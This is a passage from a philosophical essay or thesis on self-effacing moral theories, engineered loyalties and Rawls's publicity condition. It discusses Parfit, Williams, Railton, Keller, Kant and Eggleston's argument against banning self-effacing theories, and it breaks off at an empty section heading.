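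Parfit answered that the belief about promises contradicts the self-interest theory, so the belief is false if the theory is true. If the theory is false, its recommendation is no evidence for the belief. Some other false theory might recommend believing that the earth is flat, and that would be no evidence that the earth is flat.

Some people Parfit knew were not convinced, so he added an example he called "My Slavery". Two men share a desert island. Neither can deceive the other, and neither ever does what he thinks will be worse for himself. Then one of them turns himself into a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats even when doing so is worse for him. He has a bomb that could destroy the island, and he forces the other man to work for him by threatening to explode it. Killing the threat-fulfiller would not help the slave, because the bomb goes off unless the threat-fulfiller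 regularly dials a secret number. The only limit on his power is that he must leave the slave's life worth living, or the slave would have nothing to lose by refusing.

The slave could end this by making himself a threat-ignorer, someone who always ignores threats whatever the consequences. His master would see the change and know that threats had become pointless. Suppose the slave can become a threat-ignorer only by coming to believe that ignoring threats is always rational. The master might still threaten him, but that risk is small and the slave's life is so wretched that, on the self-interest theory, the risk is worth taking. So he acquires the belief, and his master, seeing that threats no longer work, stops enslaving him.

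In the sequel, "How I End My Slavery", both men are unlucky. The master briefly forgets that his former slave has changed, and repeats his usual threat to get a coconut the other man has just picked. The former slave knows the threat is real, but he now believes it is rational to ignore threats, so he keeps the coconut and the master blows them both up.

Parfit thought it irrational to keep the coconut, because keeping it was disastrous for the man who did so and did nobody any good. Yet it had been rational for the man to acquire the belief on which he acted. Parfit therefore rejected the principle that if it is rational for someone to make himself believe that an act is rational, then the act is rational.

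One could defend the principle by saying that the belief stopped being useful once the master made his threat, and that the self-interest theory then implied that the former slave should drop it. Parfit replied in a note that this is no help in defending promises, because when keeping a particular promise would be worse for someone, the theory likewise implies that he should drop his belief in keeping it. The repaired principle would therefore fail to apply in exactly the cases its defenders wanted it for.

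David Gauthier took the opposite view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to make the choices that express it. Someone who agrees with him may think that the former slave died from bad luck rather than bad judgement. This disagreement is hard to settle because it depends on whether we should assess a choice by itself or as part of a policy. But Gauthier's principle is about which choices are rational, so it gives no support to a factual belief that someone acquired because it was useful. If the former slave had freed himself by coming to believe that the bomb was a dud, his belief would still have been false.

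### Consequentialism and pure do-gooders

According to consequentialism, everyone should try to make outcomes as good as possible. Parfit called someone who is always disposed to do this a pure do-gooder, and thought a world of pure do-gooders would probably be worse than one where people had more ordinary motives. Most happiness comes from acting on strong desires, such as love for particular people or the wish to do good work, and pure do-gooders would seldom act on these. People also deceive themselves about what would be best. For example, someone who wants his rival dead can easily persuade himself that the death would be for the best, so it is better if people are strongly reluctant to kill even when they think killing would do good.

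Consequentialism therefore implies that people in general should not be pure do-gooders. It may imply that a few should be, since most people won't become pure do-gooders, and a rich person who gave up most of his own pleasures could relieve a great deal of suffering.

Parfit's example of someone with better motives is Clare, who loves her child. She gives him a benefit when she could have given a stranger a much greater one. As a consequentialist, she thinks she has acted wrongly. But she also thinks it would be wrong to rid herself of her love, because people with such love do more good on the whole than they would without it. Parfit called acts like hers "blameless wrongdoing".

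Clare knows the theory and what it implies about her choice, and she goes on loving her child. Consequentialism is self-effacing only if people cannot combine the most useful motives with a belief in it, and perhaps they cannot. If people often thought of themselves as doing wrong blamelessly, they might stop taking wrongdoing seriously. They might also steal less if they thought stealing wrong in itself and not just because of its effects. Parfit mentioned such possibilities but doubted that they would make the theory wholly self-effacing.

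One reason for his doubt was that circumstances change. Suppose everyone gives up consequentialism for an improved version of common-sense morality and forgets why. Years later, something in this morality starts to increase the risk of nuclear war. Nobody would revise it for that reason, because nobody would remember that people had adopted it for its effects. So Parfit thought a few people should keep believing consequentialism and keep evidence of what everyone else had done. If the new morality became dangerous, they could publish the evidence. This would work only because the others would lose confidence in their moral beliefs once they learned that these came from self-deception.

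### Williams's dilemma

Eggleston quotes Williams's remark in *Morality* (1972) about utilitarianism's capacity "to annihilate itself". Williams presented this as a dilemma. If utilitarianism is false, it is better that people not believe it. If it is true, and believing it makes people less happy, it is still better that they not believe it.

A utilitarian could accept every step of this and still think that utilitarianism is true. The dilemma leaves open whether it is. Williams later asked whether the fact that nobody ought to accept a theory shows that it is unacceptable "or merely that no one ought to accept it". Parfit agreed that these are separate questions. Whether we ought morally to try to believe a theory depends on the effects of believing it, but as seekers of truth we ought to base our beliefs on the case for the theory. A utilitarian can also reject the factual assumption about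 the effects of believing utilitarianism, as Parfit was inclined to do for consequentialism in general.

Williams also objected that a wholly self-effacing theory fails to do what a moral theory is for, because it "determines nothing of how thought in the world is conducted". Parfit found this puzzling. If people give up consequentialism because it requires them to, then their new beliefs are an effect of their old one, and the outcome is as good as it can be. This is true, but it does not fully answer Williams. A theory that people once believed can affect what they think now without helping them to think about anything new. Parfit's own worry about the nuclear war is of this kind.

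If a moral theory implies that we should not believe it, how serious that is depends on the nature of morality. If moral theories are true or false in the way that theories about the age of the earth are, the true one need not be good for anyone to believe. But if morality is something people construct to live together, a theory they could not openly accept arguably fails to serve that purpose. Parfit said it would take at least a book to decide between these views, and he left the question open.

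### Loyalties that someone had good reason to instil

The principle that Parfit rejected has a counterpart for loyalty: if someone has good reason to make a person loyal to something, that thing merits her loyalty.

Suppose the owner of a fishing boat can find only a mediocre captain. He knows that in bad weather a crew that trusts its captain does better than one that argues, so he spreads stories about the captain's seamanship. The men become devoted to the captain, and they survive two storms that might have drowned them if they had stopped to argue. The owner had a good reason to encourage their devotion, and it has helped them, but the captain is still mediocre. If one of the men turns down a place on a better-run boat because he thinks no other captain could keep him as safe, he is making a mistake.

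Unlike a belief about promises, a loyalty can affect whether its object deserves it. The captain may become more careful because twelve men trust him with their lives, and after a few years he may deserve their trust. But he would then deserve it because of what he had done for them, even if the owner had started the stories as a joke.

Someone's need to hide how she encouraged an attachment also doesn't show that its object is unworthy. Suppose a grandmother wants her sullen grandson to get to know his great-uncle, who repairs motorcycles. The boy refuses anything she recommends, so she remarks at dinner that his great-uncle never lets anybody into the workshop without an invitation. By Saturday the boy has talked his way in, and a year later they are close friends. Her plan would have failed if he had known about it at the start, because he was fifteen and contrary. His great-uncle is as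 patient and funny as the boy thinks he is.

Secrecy can still be evidence against a devotion, because people who encourage devotion to something worthless usually have to hide what they are doing. Someone who discovers such a secret therefore has a reason to look again at what she is devoted to. It helps to ask what would have gone wrong if she had known. The boy would have refused to visit a man worth visiting, whereas the fishermen would have discovered that the stories about their captain were false.

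Parfit also argued that a person can be right to acquire a disposition and then act wrongly because of it. In his example, a man's enemy threatens to have the man's children killed unless he lets himself be filmed performing an obscene act. The man ought to agree, even though he knows the enemy will later use the film to blackmail him into helping with minor crimes. When he helps with those crimes to save his career, he still acts wrongly. Similarly, a soldier may have been right to let himself grow attached to his unit, because an unattached soldier would have endangered everyone in it, but that does not make it right for him to lie to an inquiry on its behalf.

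In one respect, the comparison is too favorable to people who engineer loyalties. Parfit's slave decided to change his own beliefs and was the one who benefited, whereas the fishermen had no say. They could complain about this even if the stories saved their lives.

### The hospital visitor

Philosophers often use friendship to discuss self-effacement. Stocker (1976), in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, argued that it is good for people to be moved by what they value and to value what moves them. He thought modern ethical theories make this impossible. People moved by what these theories call valuable would miss out on love and friendship, while people moved by their friends would have a split between their motives and their values, which he loosely called schizophrenia.

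In his best-known example, you are in hospital after a long illness when Smith visits to cheer you up. You are delighted until you discover that he came because he thought it was his duty. Woodcock (2021), in *Virtue Ethics Must be Self-Effacing to be Normatively Significant*, points out that the source of Smith's sense of duty hardly matters. He might be a utilitarian, a communist or a man pursuing his own long-term interests, and most readers would still feel that he had not come as a friend.

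In this story, Smith knows why he came, but you did not. Your delight ended because it rested on a false belief about his motive. It resembles the recruit's loyalty to her commander, except that nobody staged anything in Smith's case. The story does not show that Smith would care less about anyone if he learned something new.

Williams made a related point in "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976). A man can save only one of several people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If he saves her because she is his wife and because it is permissible to save one's wife in situations of this kind, he has "one thought too many". The extra thought may well be true, but Williams objects that the man needed it to motivate him. His wife might reasonably hope that the thought of her would be enough, though she would hardly want him to be shocked to learn that saving her was permissible.

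### The sophisticated consequentialist

In "Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality" (1984), Peter Railton tried to show how a consequentialist could be a good friend or husband. In his example, a friend remarks on how devoted Juan is to his wife, Linda. Juan answers that he loves her and that it means a lot to him to do things for her. He discusses morality only when his friend presses him about it, adding that the world is better when people can have marriages like his, and that nobody could have one if everybody were always asking whose needs were greatest.

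Juan and Linda work in different cities and see each other every other week. One week she sounds miserable, so he makes an extra trip. He might have done more good by sending the fare to a charity to dig a well in a village short of water. Railton thought that a consequentialist could still approve of Juan's character, since people who could stay away at such a moment might do less good over a lifetime. Parfit said something similar about Clare.

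Railton called someone like Juan a sophisticated consequentialist. Juan does not usually act for the sake of doing what is right, but he would try to live differently if he did not think his way of life morally defensible. Meeting this counterfactual condition makes him a consequentialist even though he rarely thinks about the theory.

Critics have doubted that anyone who meets Railton's condition could be a real friend. Linda might accept that Juan would leave her if she started poisoning the neighbours. She might mind more that he would also change his life if it turned out that, through no fault of hers, marriages like theirs did more harm than good. Railton's condition does allow for this, but it applies to Juan's whole way of life and not to every weekend, so Linda need not fear that he will cancel a visit because a village needs water badly enough. Whether that should satisfy her depends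 partly on how unconditional one thinks love ought to be.

The condition is easy to confuse with dependence on ignorance, since both concern what someone would do if he came to believe something else. An ignorance-dependent attachment would end if its holder learned something that is already true. Juan would change his life if he came to believe that it was morally indefensible, but on the facts as Railton described them, it is defensible, so there is no awkward truth to keep from him.

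### Whether virtue ethics does better

Many readers took Stocker's argument as a reason to prefer virtue ethics, which starts from good character instead of duties or outcomes. Simon Keller disagreed, arguing in "Virtue Ethics Is Self-Effacing" (2007) that virtue ethics is self-effacing too. He called a theory self-effacing if it implies that people should sometimes not be moved by the reasons that justify their acts. This is a much weaker charge than Parfit's, because someone can fully believe a theory without being moved by it at a particular moment.

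Woodcock retells Keller's example, in which three people help a family of hikers who are struggling to set up camp in a storm. Arthur helps because the hikers are cold, wet and tired. Benjamin helps because he wants to act generously and sees that this would be generous. Christine helps because she wants to do what a fully virtuous person would do. Arthur seems the most admirable, although he is the only one not thinking about what makes his act virtuous. So virtue ethics too implies that people should often ignore the justification it gives for their actions. Parfit similarly compared a man who relieves suffering because he sympathises with the sufferers and a man who does so because he wants to think of himself as good.

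Defenders of virtue ethics may say that Christine has misunderstood their advice. Someone can act as a virtuous person would without having the words "virtuous person" in mind, as Arthur does. Keller anticipated this reply and pointed out that other theories can use it too, since a consequentialist can do what will have the best results without thinking about results.

Martinez (2011), in *Is Virtue Ethics Self-Effacing?*, distinguished self-effacement from indirection. In Woodcock's account, Martinez held that indirection is harmless, because the reasons that justify an act do not conflict with the motives for it. A woman who attends to what a beggar needs, rather than to the virtue of beneficence, is being beneficent, and she can say so if someone asks. By contrast, Martinez thought modern theories set people's reasons against their motives.

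Woodcock doubts that this contrast exists. A follower of Kant who visits a friend for the friend's own sake is treating him as an end in himself, so his motive fits his justification as well as hers does. Woodcock also complains that nobody has given evidence that a gap between reasons and motives harms people. Brave people set aside thoughts of their own safety, and forgiving people try not to dwell on what others have done to them, but we don't usually think they are ill.

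Glen Pettigrove, in an essay with the same title as Martinez's, argued that the problem comes from tracing everything good to a single value. Painting and comforting a child require different thoughts, and if one value lay behind both, people would have to put it out of mind to do either well. A virtue ethicist who accepts many separate values avoids this problem. Woodcock replies that even she will sometimes have to suppress a fundamental justification. Her time is limited, so she will sometimes need to ask whether her hospital visits leave enough time for her work and her children. If she decides that they do and then goes to the hospital, she has checked her friendship against her other commitments, which is not so different from what we disliked in Smith.

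This reply seems right, but it also makes Keller's kind of self-effacement look less alarming. Few patients would be hurt to hear that a visitor had glanced at her diary before coming. Woodcock himself suggests that virtue ethicists should consider treating self-effacement as a psychological challenge that people can live with.

### Inattention and ignorance

Arthur and Juan show that a motive or attachment need not depend on ignorance of a fact just because the person isn't thinking about that fact. If someone reminded Arthur that helping strangers is generous, he would agree and go on hammering in tent pegs. Juan can explain over a drink why the world is better for marriages like his and then go home to Linda.

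Chappell and Yetter-Chappell (2016), in *Virtue and Salience*, apply a similar idea to virtues that seem to require false beliefs, such as modesty or thinking better of one's friends than the evidence supports. They argue that these virtues place demands on what we find salient, not on what we believe. A loyal friend can know that her friend usually sings flat and, at his concert, be more struck by how hard he has practised.

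In some cases between these two, a friendship can survive knowledge of its origin even though thinking about that origin may interrupt tender feelings. A man may know that he met his best friend because his daughter's first school put her in the friend's carpool to save petrol. If he thinks about petrol during a heart-to-heart, his tenderness fades, but it returns, and the next evening he is as fond of his friend as ever.

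So people who engineer loyalties cannot defend themselves by pointing out that all good friends keep some thoughts in the background. Juan put his own thoughts there and can return to them whenever he likes, but the recruit cannot do the same with the rope because she has never heard of it.

### Hiding a justification and hiding a cause

Most of these discussions concern a justification that people ignore or forget, whereas an engineered loyalty usually involves a hidden cause. Even a single attachment can have one without the other.

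Suppose a hospital finds that elderly patients recover faster if the same volunteer visits them every week. Its coordinator wants Ines to visit a retired bus driver. The coordinator does not tell Ines about the research, because she thinks volunteers who know about it start treating their visits as medicine. She also falsely tells Ines that the bus driver asked for her by name. Ines is touched, goes to see him, and becomes fond of him.

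The coordinator has hidden both a justification for the visits and a cause of Ines's affection. If Ines hears about the research, she learns of a reason in favour of visiting. She might be a little self-conscious for a week or two, but it would be strange if she thought less of the bus driver. But if she learns that he never asked for her, she loses one of her reasons to be fond of him. She may have found others by then, such as his stories about the night route, but her belief that he had chosen her was false.

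The same fact can sometimes both justify people in adopting a morality and explain why they adopted it. In Parfit's story about forgotten consequentialism, the good effects of common-sense morality do both. Most people would be glad to hear that their morality has good effects, but they would be disturbed to learn that they believe it only because of those effects and not because they had any reason to think it true.

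When someone defends an engineered loyalty by citing its benefits, we can therefore ask which hidden fact would end the loyalty. The commander may say that a unit whose members are loyal to him loses fewer soldiers. If this is true, he could announce it on parade, and the recruit would probably be pleased, but her loyalty would end if he announced what he did to the rope. The benefits of her loyalty may explain why he wanted it, but they are not what he has to hide, so the fact that a good friendship can leave its justification unspoken does not excuse him.

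## Rawls's publicity condition and its critics

The commander could tell his soldiers that loyal units lose fewer people, but not what he did to the rope. Kant thought this kind of difference could reveal injustice in politics, and Rawls later built a more demanding requirement of openness into his theory of justice. Both wrote about states and the people they govern, so their arguments may not apply to a soldier's loyalty to his commander.

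### Kant's negative test

Kant set out his publicity test in an appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on publicity explains, the test is purely negative. A political maxim is wrong if it is incompatible with publicity, but a compatible maxim may still be wrong. The test applies to maxims, not to particular acts. For example, American agencies sometimes refuse even to confirm that a document exists, because confirming it would reveal the document's contents, but they can publish the general rule under which they refuse.

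Kant gives the example of a large state divided in two by a smaller neighbour's territory. If the large state announced that it was entitled to absorb such neighbours, the small states would unite against it, and Kant took this as a sign that the maxim is unjust. But a state that nobody could resist would lose nothing by the announcement. Kant accepted that a ruler with irresistible power could openly threaten rebels with death. Similarly, a commander whom everyone feared could openly describe the trick with the rope without losing any soldiers, though they would obey him without feeling grateful.

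Kant seems to have imagined a public of ideally rational people, who would reject a maxim because they found it unacceptable and not because they were strong enough to block it. His examples do not explain how such people would decide.

### A condition on principles of justice

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own class, talents or idea of a good life. He called this imagined situation the original position. Five formal conditions limit the choosers to principles that are general, universal in application, public, able to rank conflicting claims, and final, so that no higher standard overrides them.

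Universality requires that everyone can understand the principles and act on them. A principle fails this condition if it is reasonable to follow only while other people follow a different one, so Sidgwick's rules for an enlightened few would fail. Publicity goes further because the choosers assume that everyone will know as much about the principles as if they had all agreed to them.

Suppose every household on a street understands, accepts and follows the rule that each should clear the snow from its own stretch of pavement unless somebody at home is ill. But each household thinks that the others allow themselves no exceptions, so nobody likes to use a mere cold as an excuse. If the neighbours discovered that they had all been following the same lenient rule, they might clear less snow the next winter. The rule is universal, but some of its good effects depend on people not knowing that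 their neighbours accept it too. The publicity condition requires the choosers to judge the rule by the effects it would have if everyone knew that everyone accepted it.

Rawls defended these conditions by appealing to the purpose of principles of justice, which is to settle the claims people make on their institutions and on one another. A tenant and a landlord, for example, cannot settle a dispute by a principle that one of them has never heard of. Rawls did not claim that the conditions follow from the meaning of "morality", because he thought a definition "cannot settle any fundamental question".

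The condition does not exclude utilitarianism, though a reader of Sidgwick might expect it to. Rawls assumed that the traditional theories all meet his formal conditions, and he treated utilitarianism as a proposal to make the principle of utility society's public standard. Its defenders therefore have to show more than that officials who secretly followed the principle would make people happier. They must also show that it does well when everyone knows about it, including those who would have to give something up so that others can have more.

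Rawls called a society well-ordered if everyone accepts the same principles of justice and knows that the others do, and if the main institutions satisfy those principles and people know this too. Its principles must be acceptable given true general beliefs about human beings, and their justification must come from "the conditions of our life as we know it". In a footnote he concluded that this rules out Plato's noble lie. It also rules out promoting a religion one does not believe in to prop up a society that could not otherwise survive, as the Grand Inquisitor does in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*.

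### The three levels

In *Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory*, Rawls (1980) distinguished three levels of publicity. He kept the distinction in *Political Liberalism* (2005), first published in 1993. To illustrate the levels, suppose a country awards university places by examination because its citizens believe that everyone should have a fair chance.

At the first level, citizens accept the same principles, know that others accept them, and can see from evidence open to everyone that the main institutions satisfy them. The country fails at this level if officials secretly add marks for the children of party members.

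The second level concerns the general beliefs people rely on in accepting those principles, such as beliefs about human nature and how institutions work. Citizens must be able to support these beliefs by shared methods of inquiry. Suppose people accept the examination only because they think private coaching makes no difference to the results, while the ministry has unpublished studies showing that it makes a large difference. Nobody has altered marks or broken a rule, but citizens accept the system because of a mistake the ministry could correct.

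At the third level, the full justification of the principles is available to everyone. It includes the philosophical explanation of why the theory takes the form it does, such as why people in the original position know so little about themselves. Rawls asked only that the justification be available, since many people will not want to take philosophy that far. A citizen who never reads it has not been deceived, unless the published case for the examination is a pretence and the officials who designed it mainly wanted to keep ambitious young people too busy to protest.

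*Political Liberalism* also narrowed what citizens have to share. In the well-ordered society of *A Theory of Justice*, everyone affirmed the same liberal philosophy. Rawls came to think this impossible, because people who are free to think for themselves will keep disagreeing about religion and philosophy. But they can still share a conception of justice. Cohen's Presbyterian and Catholic twins could both support religious liberty, each for her own church's reasons, and neither faith would have to meet the publicity condition.

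### Why publicity matters

Rawls's reasons for the condition are not equally strong. He wanted principles that would be stable, so that people who grew up under just institutions would acquire a desire to uphold them, usually one strong enough to correct injustices as they arose. People are more likely to support institutions that they regard as just. But a successful lie might win their support as well as the truth would, because they respond to their belief that the institutions are just. Stability is therefore a reason for openness only if lies tend to come out, or if they take more effort to maintain than they are worth. Stability also matters only when the institutions deserve to last, since, as Rawls pointed out, a balance of hatred and hostility can be stable too.

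Rawls also thought that people learn from public principles. A girl who hears judges and ministers defend their decisions by principles that treat everyone as an equal learns to see herself as someone they owe a justification. She cannot learn this from principles that officials keep to themselves. She could learn it from officials who only pretended to follow such principles, but the lesson would be false, because they would not be giving her the justification she had learned to expect.

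The strongest reason for the condition is respect for citizens as free and equal. People are born into a society, cannot easily leave it, and must obey its laws. Its institutions also shape their characters and ambitions. Rawls held that citizens should be in a position to know about these influences and accept them. A lie that was never discovered could keep a society stable forever and still leave its citizens unable to do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a closely related argument from political autonomy, which holds that people have a strong interest in understanding the constraints they live under and endorsing the reasons for them.

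The entry adds an argument from civic friendship. Members of an orchestra miss part of what is good about playing together if they cannot hear one another. Citizens likewise miss something if they cannot tell whether others are doing their part to keep society just.

### How much people must be able to check

Some followers of Rawls conclude from these arguments that principles of justice must be definite enough for people to know what the principles require, must depend on information people can obtain, and must let people tell roughly how far others are complying. For example, Rawls preferred principles about income and opportunities to principles about welfare, partly because nobody can measure welfare accurately.

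Cohen objected that the publicity condition would exclude demands that are obviously just. Suppose a society condemns men who leave most of the housework to their wives for no good reason. A husband says that he can't do the washing-up because his back hurts. To know whether he is doing his share, his wife would need to know how much it hurts and how the rest of their burdens compare. She can't know this precisely, but it would be absurd to conclude that justice has nothing to do with who does the washing-up. Cohen's other example was Britain in the Second World War, when everyone was supposed to "do his bit". Nobody could have said exactly how much that was, and some could not tell whether they were doing enough. Cohen thought that justice could require a good-faith effort.

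Defenders of the condition can reply that precision matters more as the sacrifice grows relative to the benefit. The husband risks only a few evenings of washing dishes. Someone who gives up a career she loves because she thinks justice requires it has a much stronger claim to know whether it does, and whether others are making similar sacrifices or just benefiting from hers.

Cohen's objection does not apply to the ban on deception. A husband's claim about back pain may be hard to check whether he is guessing honestly or has invented the pain, but he depends on deceiving his wife only if he has invented it.

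### From love to a sense of justice

Rawls applied the condition to principles and institutions, but he also described how people become attached to one another and, eventually, to justice. Small children cannot judge whether their parents' orders are reasonable, but he thought they want to do as their parents ask because they love and trust them. He thought this love develops only if the parents first love the child and show it. Later, in schools, teams and workplaces, people come to like and trust others who do their part "with evident intention" under rules that everyone knows to be fair. Finally, when they see that just institutions benefit them and the people they care about, they come to want to act justly even towards strangers.

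Rawls presented these steps as psychological tendencies, and thought they all rested on a deeper tendency to answer in kind. A child's love for his parents responds to what he takes them to intend. It is not a means to getting fed, or merely a habit that rewards have produced. The cause of his love is therefore also a reason he could give for it, and learning more about that cause would ordinarily strengthen the love. A grown woman who hears that her father sat up with her for six nights when she had pneumonia learns something about how she came to love him, and she will probably love him more.

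The staged rescue exploits the same tendency. The recruit responded to apparent good will with loyalty, as people normally do. Rawls noticed that cooperation depends on the ability to see things from another person's point of view, and that exploiting others takes this ability too. In the society he describes, parents who seem to love their children really do, and colleagues who seem to be doing their part really are. His account does not imply that people would respond differently to a good imitation.

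### Finding out how one became just

Near the end of the book, Rawls imagined someone who begins to doubt his sense of justice because he has been thinking about where it came from. His scruples feel like inhibitions he cannot explain. Perhaps his parents' anxieties and his social class produced them. Rawls conceded that if such accidents largely explain the scruples, and there is nothing else to say in their favour, he has no reason to let them govern his life.

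In a well-ordered society, Rawls thought, a person could see that his convictions match principles he would choose in a fair situation. He could also see that the same principles governed his education, and that his teachers gave him reasons as soon as he could follow them. His sense of justice would then not be "a compulsive psychological mechanism cleverly installed by those in authority" to make him serve their interests. He could revise any convictions that turned out not to match the principles.

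This reply concerns both the soundness of the man's convictions and the way other people treated him, but his convictions can be sound even if he was treated badly. Suppose a government puts a harmless drug in the water that makes everyone fair-minded. Ten years later it discloses this, and people find on reflection that they are glad to be fair-minded and can defend every judgement they make. Their sense of justice has survived disclosure, and it matches the principles they would choose. But Rawls did not want moral education to be simply a series of causes that ends in the right feelings, which is how the drug works. The citizens can object to being drugged and still believe that cheating is wrong.

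A suspicious person may also find Rawls's reassurance too easy. If her upbringing shaped her convictions about justice, it presumably also shaped her opinion that the original position is a fair place from which to choose. Rawls tried to build the original position from weak assumptions that nearly everyone would grant, which should reduce the worry but can't remove it entirely, because any judgement she uses to assess her other judgements also has a history. He also admitted that someone who expected people in the original position to choose the principle of utility would think that autonomy means acting on that principle.

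Rawls made these claims only about a well-ordered society. He agreed with Freud that many people's actual moral feelings are punitive and blind, and keep much of the harshness of the authority that instilled them. So he did not claim that people's current loyalties would survive an honest account of how they formed.

### Eggleston's three versions

Philosophers who invoke publicity do not always mean the same condition. Eggleston distinguishes three, each of which rules out everything that the previous one does and more besides:

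- A ban on self-effacing theories rejects a theory if there could be circumstances in which it requires everyone it applies to not to accept it.
- A ban on esoteric theories rejects a theory if there could be circumstances in which it requires even one such person not to accept it.
- Rawls's condition also rejects a theory that everyone may accept but that they could not openly acknowledge to one another.

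The ban on self-effacing theories allows a theory that only a few scholars should believe, but the ban on esoteric theories rules it out. Both bans allow the snow rule if nobody ever has to give it up, but the rule may fail Rawls's condition because it works less well once the neighbours have discussed it.

Eggleston argues that even the weakest of these conditions, the ban on self-effacing theories, is unreasonable. If he is right, the others are unreasonable too, since any theory that violates the weakest condition violates them all.

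Eggleston first considers arguments for the publicity condition. He quotes Samuel Scheffler's reply to Rawls that if the condition rests on its seeming reasonable, a consequentialist can simply say that it does not seem reasonable to him. Eggleston also uses Parfit's distinction between a belief's truth and its usefulness to answer the objection that a theory is in bad faith if it recommends beliefs that are false according to the theory itself.

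### The charge of begging the question

Eggleston's own first argument starts from the fact that people cannot simply decide to stop accepting a moral theory, the way they can decide not to steal a bicycle. A theory can therefore require people not to accept it only by requiring other acts that would have this result, such as changing what schools teach or burning certain books. So a ban on self-effacing theories is a ban on theories that ever require such acts.

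Moral theories disagree about which acts are right, including acts of teaching a moral theory. A consequentialist thinks that whether to teach a theory depends on the results of teaching it. Someone who rejects consequentialism at the outset because it might require the wrong kind of teaching has assumed that the consequentialist is mistaken about teaching.

This seems right as a criticism of people who use publicity as a neutral test that any theory must pass before we consider its merits, but it is less damaging to Rawls. Eggleston allows that a moral claim can count against a theory if the claim belongs to a rival theory, or at least a sketch of one, and Rawls said that his formal conditions depend on the soundness of the theory they belong to. Rawls therefore cannot use publicity to refute someone who rejects the rest of his view, and has to show instead that the view as a whole is better.

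### The disaster case

Eggleston also argues that the ban condemns nearly every plausible moral theory. He begins with theories that require people to avert disasters, meaning outcomes much worse than every alternative, when they can do so without great sacrifice. This requirement is modest enough that most people who think consequentialism is absurd would accept it. It does not require people to produce the best results, or even to avoid the worst result when that is only slightly worse than the others.

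He states the argument abstractly, so an invented case may help. A blackmailer has put a container of poison in the reservoir of a city of a million people. He will open it by remote control unless a printer delivers his pamphlet to every household in the world. The pamphlet is so persuasive that everyone who reads it will abandon ordinary morality for an otherwise identical code that does not require people to keep promises made on Sundays. The printer has the paper, and the job will take her a week.

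The argument then goes as follows:

1. Ordinary morality requires people to avert disasters when they can do so at little cost to themselves.
2. The printer can only print the pamphlet or refuse.
3. If she refuses, a million people die, which is far worse than a world with some broken promises.
4. So ordinary morality requires her to print the pamphlet.
5. If she prints it, everyone will stop accepting ordinary morality.
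6. So there could be circumstances in which ordinary morality requires something that leads everyone not to accept it, which makes it self-effacing.

The ban rejects any theory for which such circumstances are possible, even though nothing like this will ever happen. But the pamphlet must not do too much harm. If it turned its readers into murderers, the deaths in the city might no longer be much worse than the alternative, and the requirement to avert disasters would not apply.

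The argument also works against theories that give no weight to disasters. Suppose a woman must either tell a lie or do something that will cause every rational being to give up Kant's moral theory. If Kant's theory forbids the lie, it requires the act that makes everyone give it up. According to Eggleston, a theory escapes the argument only if it ranks its own survival above every other value. Such a theory would require the printer to let the city drink the poison, so the ban would leave only unreasonable theories.

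This refutes the ban as he formulates it, but nothing in the printer's story depends on anyone's ignorance. She can explain in the newspaper why she is printing the pamphlet. People give up ordinary morality because a clever writer has persuaded them to, not because they have discovered how it works. Someone could therefore object to moralities that depend on misunderstanding without objecting to ordinary morality.

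Eggleston could change the case to meet this reply. Suppose the blackmailer demands that the printer secretly deceive everyone about what morality requires. If the stakes are high enough, ordinary morality will presumably require this too, so an absolute ban on deceiving people about morality also looks too strict. The deception may still be objectionable. The printer may have to deceive people to save a million lives and still regret it, but the owner of a firm has no such excuse for deceiving his staff about how he sets their bonuses.

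It is also doubtful how far the blackmail case applies to Rawls. The people in his original position compare principles by their probable effects as generally recognised standards in societies much like ours. They do not ask whether a blackmailer could ever make it right to undermine a principle. Eggleston grants that conditions about the actual world might be useful for comparing theories. He quotes David Brink, who thought that violating publicity in the actual world would make a theory less plausible. Brink held that utilitarianism, like other theories, might have to violate publicity in some merely possible circumstances, and that this was no objection to any of them.

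### Replies from Kantians and republicans

Kantians may say that Eggleston has missed the point of publicity. T. M. Scanlon, whose theory differs from Kant's but shares this concern, held that moral principles are those nobody could reasonably reject. On this approach, people must be able to justify their conduct to each person it affects. A man who deceives his neighbour about morality may be able to give a third person excellent reasons for it, but he cannot give those reasons to the neighbour and go on deceiving her. Kantians also value people's capacity to think about what they ought to do, so they regard a lie about morality itself as especially serious.

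Eggleston answers that even Kantians disagree about how strict to be when circumstances are terrible. Some relax Kant's prohibitions when dealing with evil people. Others would obey them and let the disaster happen, and Eggleston doesn't claim to refute this second group. He is writing for people who find publicity attractive but have not noticed the harm it could lead to.

Republican political philosophers think that freedom means not living under anyone's arbitrary power. In Philip Pettit's version, a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes with him, because nothing forces the master to take account of the slave's interests. A small group that secretly decides what everyone else should believe about morality seems to hold this kind of power.

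Eggleston offers three reasons why a republican might allow some esoteric morality. First, power is not arbitrary if something forces it to follow people's common interests, and secrecy might occasionally serve those interests. Second, Pettit wants states to reduce domination overall, so he would permit a little of it to prevent more. Third, Pettit leaves open whether other goals could sometimes matter more than freedom. The first reason is the weakest. A secret may serve people's interests, but it is hard to see what forces its keepers to go on serving them when nobody else can check. For example, the commander might look after the recruit perfectly for twenty years, but she could not hold him to it, because she does not know why she trusts him.

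### Transparency and public justification

Steven Wall discussed a further argument in "Public Justification and the Transparency Argument" (1996). Public justification means defending the use of political power with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. The transparency argument tries to support this requirement by appealing to the value of living in a society whose workings people can understand. According to this argument, citizens who cannot accept the state's reasons for acting cannot see their institutions as they really are and still support them.

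Wall criticises the restraint that Rawls wanted from the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him, with Joseph Raz, among those who doubt that people's interest in political autonomy is weighty enough to make governments set aside good but controversial reasons. The transparency argument also seems to have a gap, because a policy can be transparent without being publicly justified. Suppose a minister subsidises opera and says on television that she does so because opera is better for people than football. A football supporter who helps pay for the subsidy knows exactly what her reason is, even if he thinks it is terrible.

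If this is right, Rawls combined two demands that need separate arguments. People may have a claim to know how their institutions work even where they have no claim to institutions whose justification they can accept. The same distinction applies to the recruit. If the commander told her about the rope, he would no longer be hiding anything from her, but she would have no more reason than before to think what he had done was acceptable.

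### What the condition reaches

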